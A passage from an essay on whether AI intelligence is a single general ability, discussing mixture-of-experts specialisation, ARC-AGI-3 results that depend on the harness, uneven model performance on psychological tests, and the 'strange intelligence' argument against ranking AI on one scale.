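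The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active outside arithmetic problems, for example when the model had to predict the year in which a volume of a scientific journal appeared. It handled only one kind of sum, but did so in any subject. It is therefore more like the motion vision L.M. lost than like one of Gall's faculties, since a faculty for journals would have had its own arithmetic.

Some models have separate parts by design. In a "mixture of experts", each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division of experts by topic, such as biology or philosophy. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in a computer program. However, the researchers who built OLMoE, another such model, found that some of its experts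 did specialise in material such as computer code or scientific papers.

The evidence for uniformity is therefore mixed. A single training method produced all these parts, so the learning was uniform even though the finished model is not. Karmiloff-Smith proposed something similar for children, though in her account they also start with small biases.

### A model that has read about everything

An AI model's training text covers nearly everything that people write about, so a model that can discuss tax law, Portuguese verbs and beekeeping has read about all three. Its breadth therefore doesn't show that it has a power of thought that needs no knowledge of its subject. A system that had memorised a great deal about each subject would look equally broad. In the terms of the library model, the AI model has an enormous library, and its exam results don't show how much of its performance is due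 to the reader.

Small changes to a question can help show whether a model is using a general method. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores considerably. Changing the names should not affect a general method of doing arithmetic. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models simple letter-sequence puzzles of a kind that is easy to find in books, then repeated them with the alphabet in a different order. The models did much worse on the altered puzzles, whereas people coped fairly well. Both results come from older models, and newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

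The best evidence that a model's ability does not depend on content would be success in a subject missing from its training text. Such a test is hard to arrange because few subjects are missing, and even a newly invented game will have turns, walls, keys or scores like those in games described online. Success at the game would still be evidence that the model can use old knowledge in a new setting. This ability is valuable, and humans rely on it too, but it falls short of thinking without any knowledge of the subject.

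### Two scores on the same games

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet helped to set up, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test models on unfamiliar problems. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5 per cent.

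By September the results were very different. ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can look back on as it plays. The model got the lower score with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing long records of play.

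Most adults can multiply 4,817 by 326 with a pencil, but few can do it in their heads, and it would be silly to ask which shows their real ability at multiplication. Astra's two scores are a little like this. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing it with its rivals, and the 99.9% score is more relevant to what it can do with good support. Single strength assumes that there is one quantity to measure, but here a change outside the model moved the result by 37 percentage points.

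The rise in scores since March also shows that it is unsafe to assume a weakness is permanent. The cause of the rise is less clear. Better general learning would explain it, but so would a lot of practice on similar games. Chollet's definition of intelligence treats these explanations very differently because it takes into account what a system knew beforehand, but a score alone doesn't distinguish them.

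### Good at one puzzle and hopeless at the next

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a token is hidden in one of eight boxes. The player opens boxes until she finds it, and then it moves to a box that has not held it before. A good player never reopens a box she has already ruled out. When the boxes were a list of numbers, nine models got a perfect score and the other got 95%. When the boxes were a picture of a grid, six models scored below 5%. Eleven human volunteers scored 96% with the picture.

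In many of the mistakes, the models chose a box that didn't exist, so they had often failed to read the grid. For some models, a defender of uniformity can fairly reply, as with people who can't recognise faces, that perception is the problem and the thinking is intact. The stronger models mostly picked real boxes but still lost track of which ones they could rule out, even with the full record of their moves in front of them. People given the same record made hardly any mistakes.

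GPT-5 solved 28% of Raven's matrices in picture form, while Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model, solved 49%. On the picture version of the boxes, GPT-5 scored 93% and Qwen3-VL scored 3%. This is a double dissociation, like the one between Carol and Dev. Although the general factor in the exam results is real, it can't be the only thing that matters.

Models and people also differ in which tasks are hard for them. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the versions of their tests by difficulty for people and for each model. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to the human ranking. The other eight models' rankings either showed no agreement with it or showed the models doing relatively well where people did badly.

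Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest a way to measure this sort of unevenness. Two models might each solve 70 of 100 problems, one by solving the 70 easiest and the other while missing problems all over the list, including some of the simplest. Their average is the same, but only the first is predictable, and Dhar and colleagues would call it more general. They think researchers should measure how widely and reliably a model performs and stop asking how much intelligence lies behind it. This is sensible, and it doesn't assume that ability is uniform. However, it requires a list of tasks ranked by difficulty, and the ranking for people may not hold for a model.

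The gap between desk work and manual work is wider still. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a robot model called RT-2 on a mixture of robot movements and text and pictures from the web. When asked for a drink that would suit a tired person, the robot picked the energy drink, though its robot training hadn't covered that choice. The web data had helped it decide what to pick up, but the researchers noted that this data hadn't given it any new movements. It could only apply the physical skills from its robot training to new combinations of objects and instructions.

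Much of what AI models learn from text does not carry over to physical tasks. Text contains thousands of descriptions of how to tie a shoelace, but very little about how hard to pull at each moment. Robots have improved since 2023, largely because engineers have collected more examples of movement, as one would expect if physical skill has to be learned separately.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue from this unevenness that it is a mistake to place AI on a single scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weigh them. One formula for combining them might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56,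 but another equally reasonable formula would give a quite different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", describing how similar a system is to us rather than ranking it. A strange intelligence can be brilliant at something people find very hard and then make a mistake no child would make. Image-recognition systems, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in response to critics who take these errors as proof that the systems understand nothing. The experiments found that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. People also make consistent errors, such as misjudging the lengths of lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

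They argue that one bizarre mistake can't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, nor can an IQ score show that it has it. IQ tests are informative about people because people who are good at such puzzles tend to have many other abilities, which may not be true of a machine. Haznitrama and colleagues' results support the point about IQ scores. Raven's matrices are among the best single measures of *g* in humans, but the models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be a good deal higher, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near the correlation among the benchmarks themselves.

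The strongest reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel uses those same benchmarks. They say that reducing intelligence to one number throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. On the standard exams, the correlations are strong. The loadings in the study of 156 models imply that any two of the ten benchmarks correlate at about 0.75 on average. Suppose one researcher ranks the models by their average on five of the benchmarks and a rival uses the other five. Their two rankings have no test in common, and yet the scores behind them should correlate at

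(5 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.94.

For these exams, almost any reasonable formula would rank the models in nearly the same order, so a buyer who wants a model for office work can learn a lot from a single number.

The reply works for comparing models with each other on the kind of task in the exams, but not for comparing a model with a person, whose strengths are different. Haznitrama and colleagues also wrote a version of Raven's matrices that used strings of letters and symbols instead of shapes. In the multiple-choice form, GPT-5 solved 54% of these, and nine human volunteers averaged 43%. With shapes, GPT-5 solved 28%, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study. Whether GPT-5 or people are better at abstract reasoning therefore depends on how much weight the version with shapes is given.
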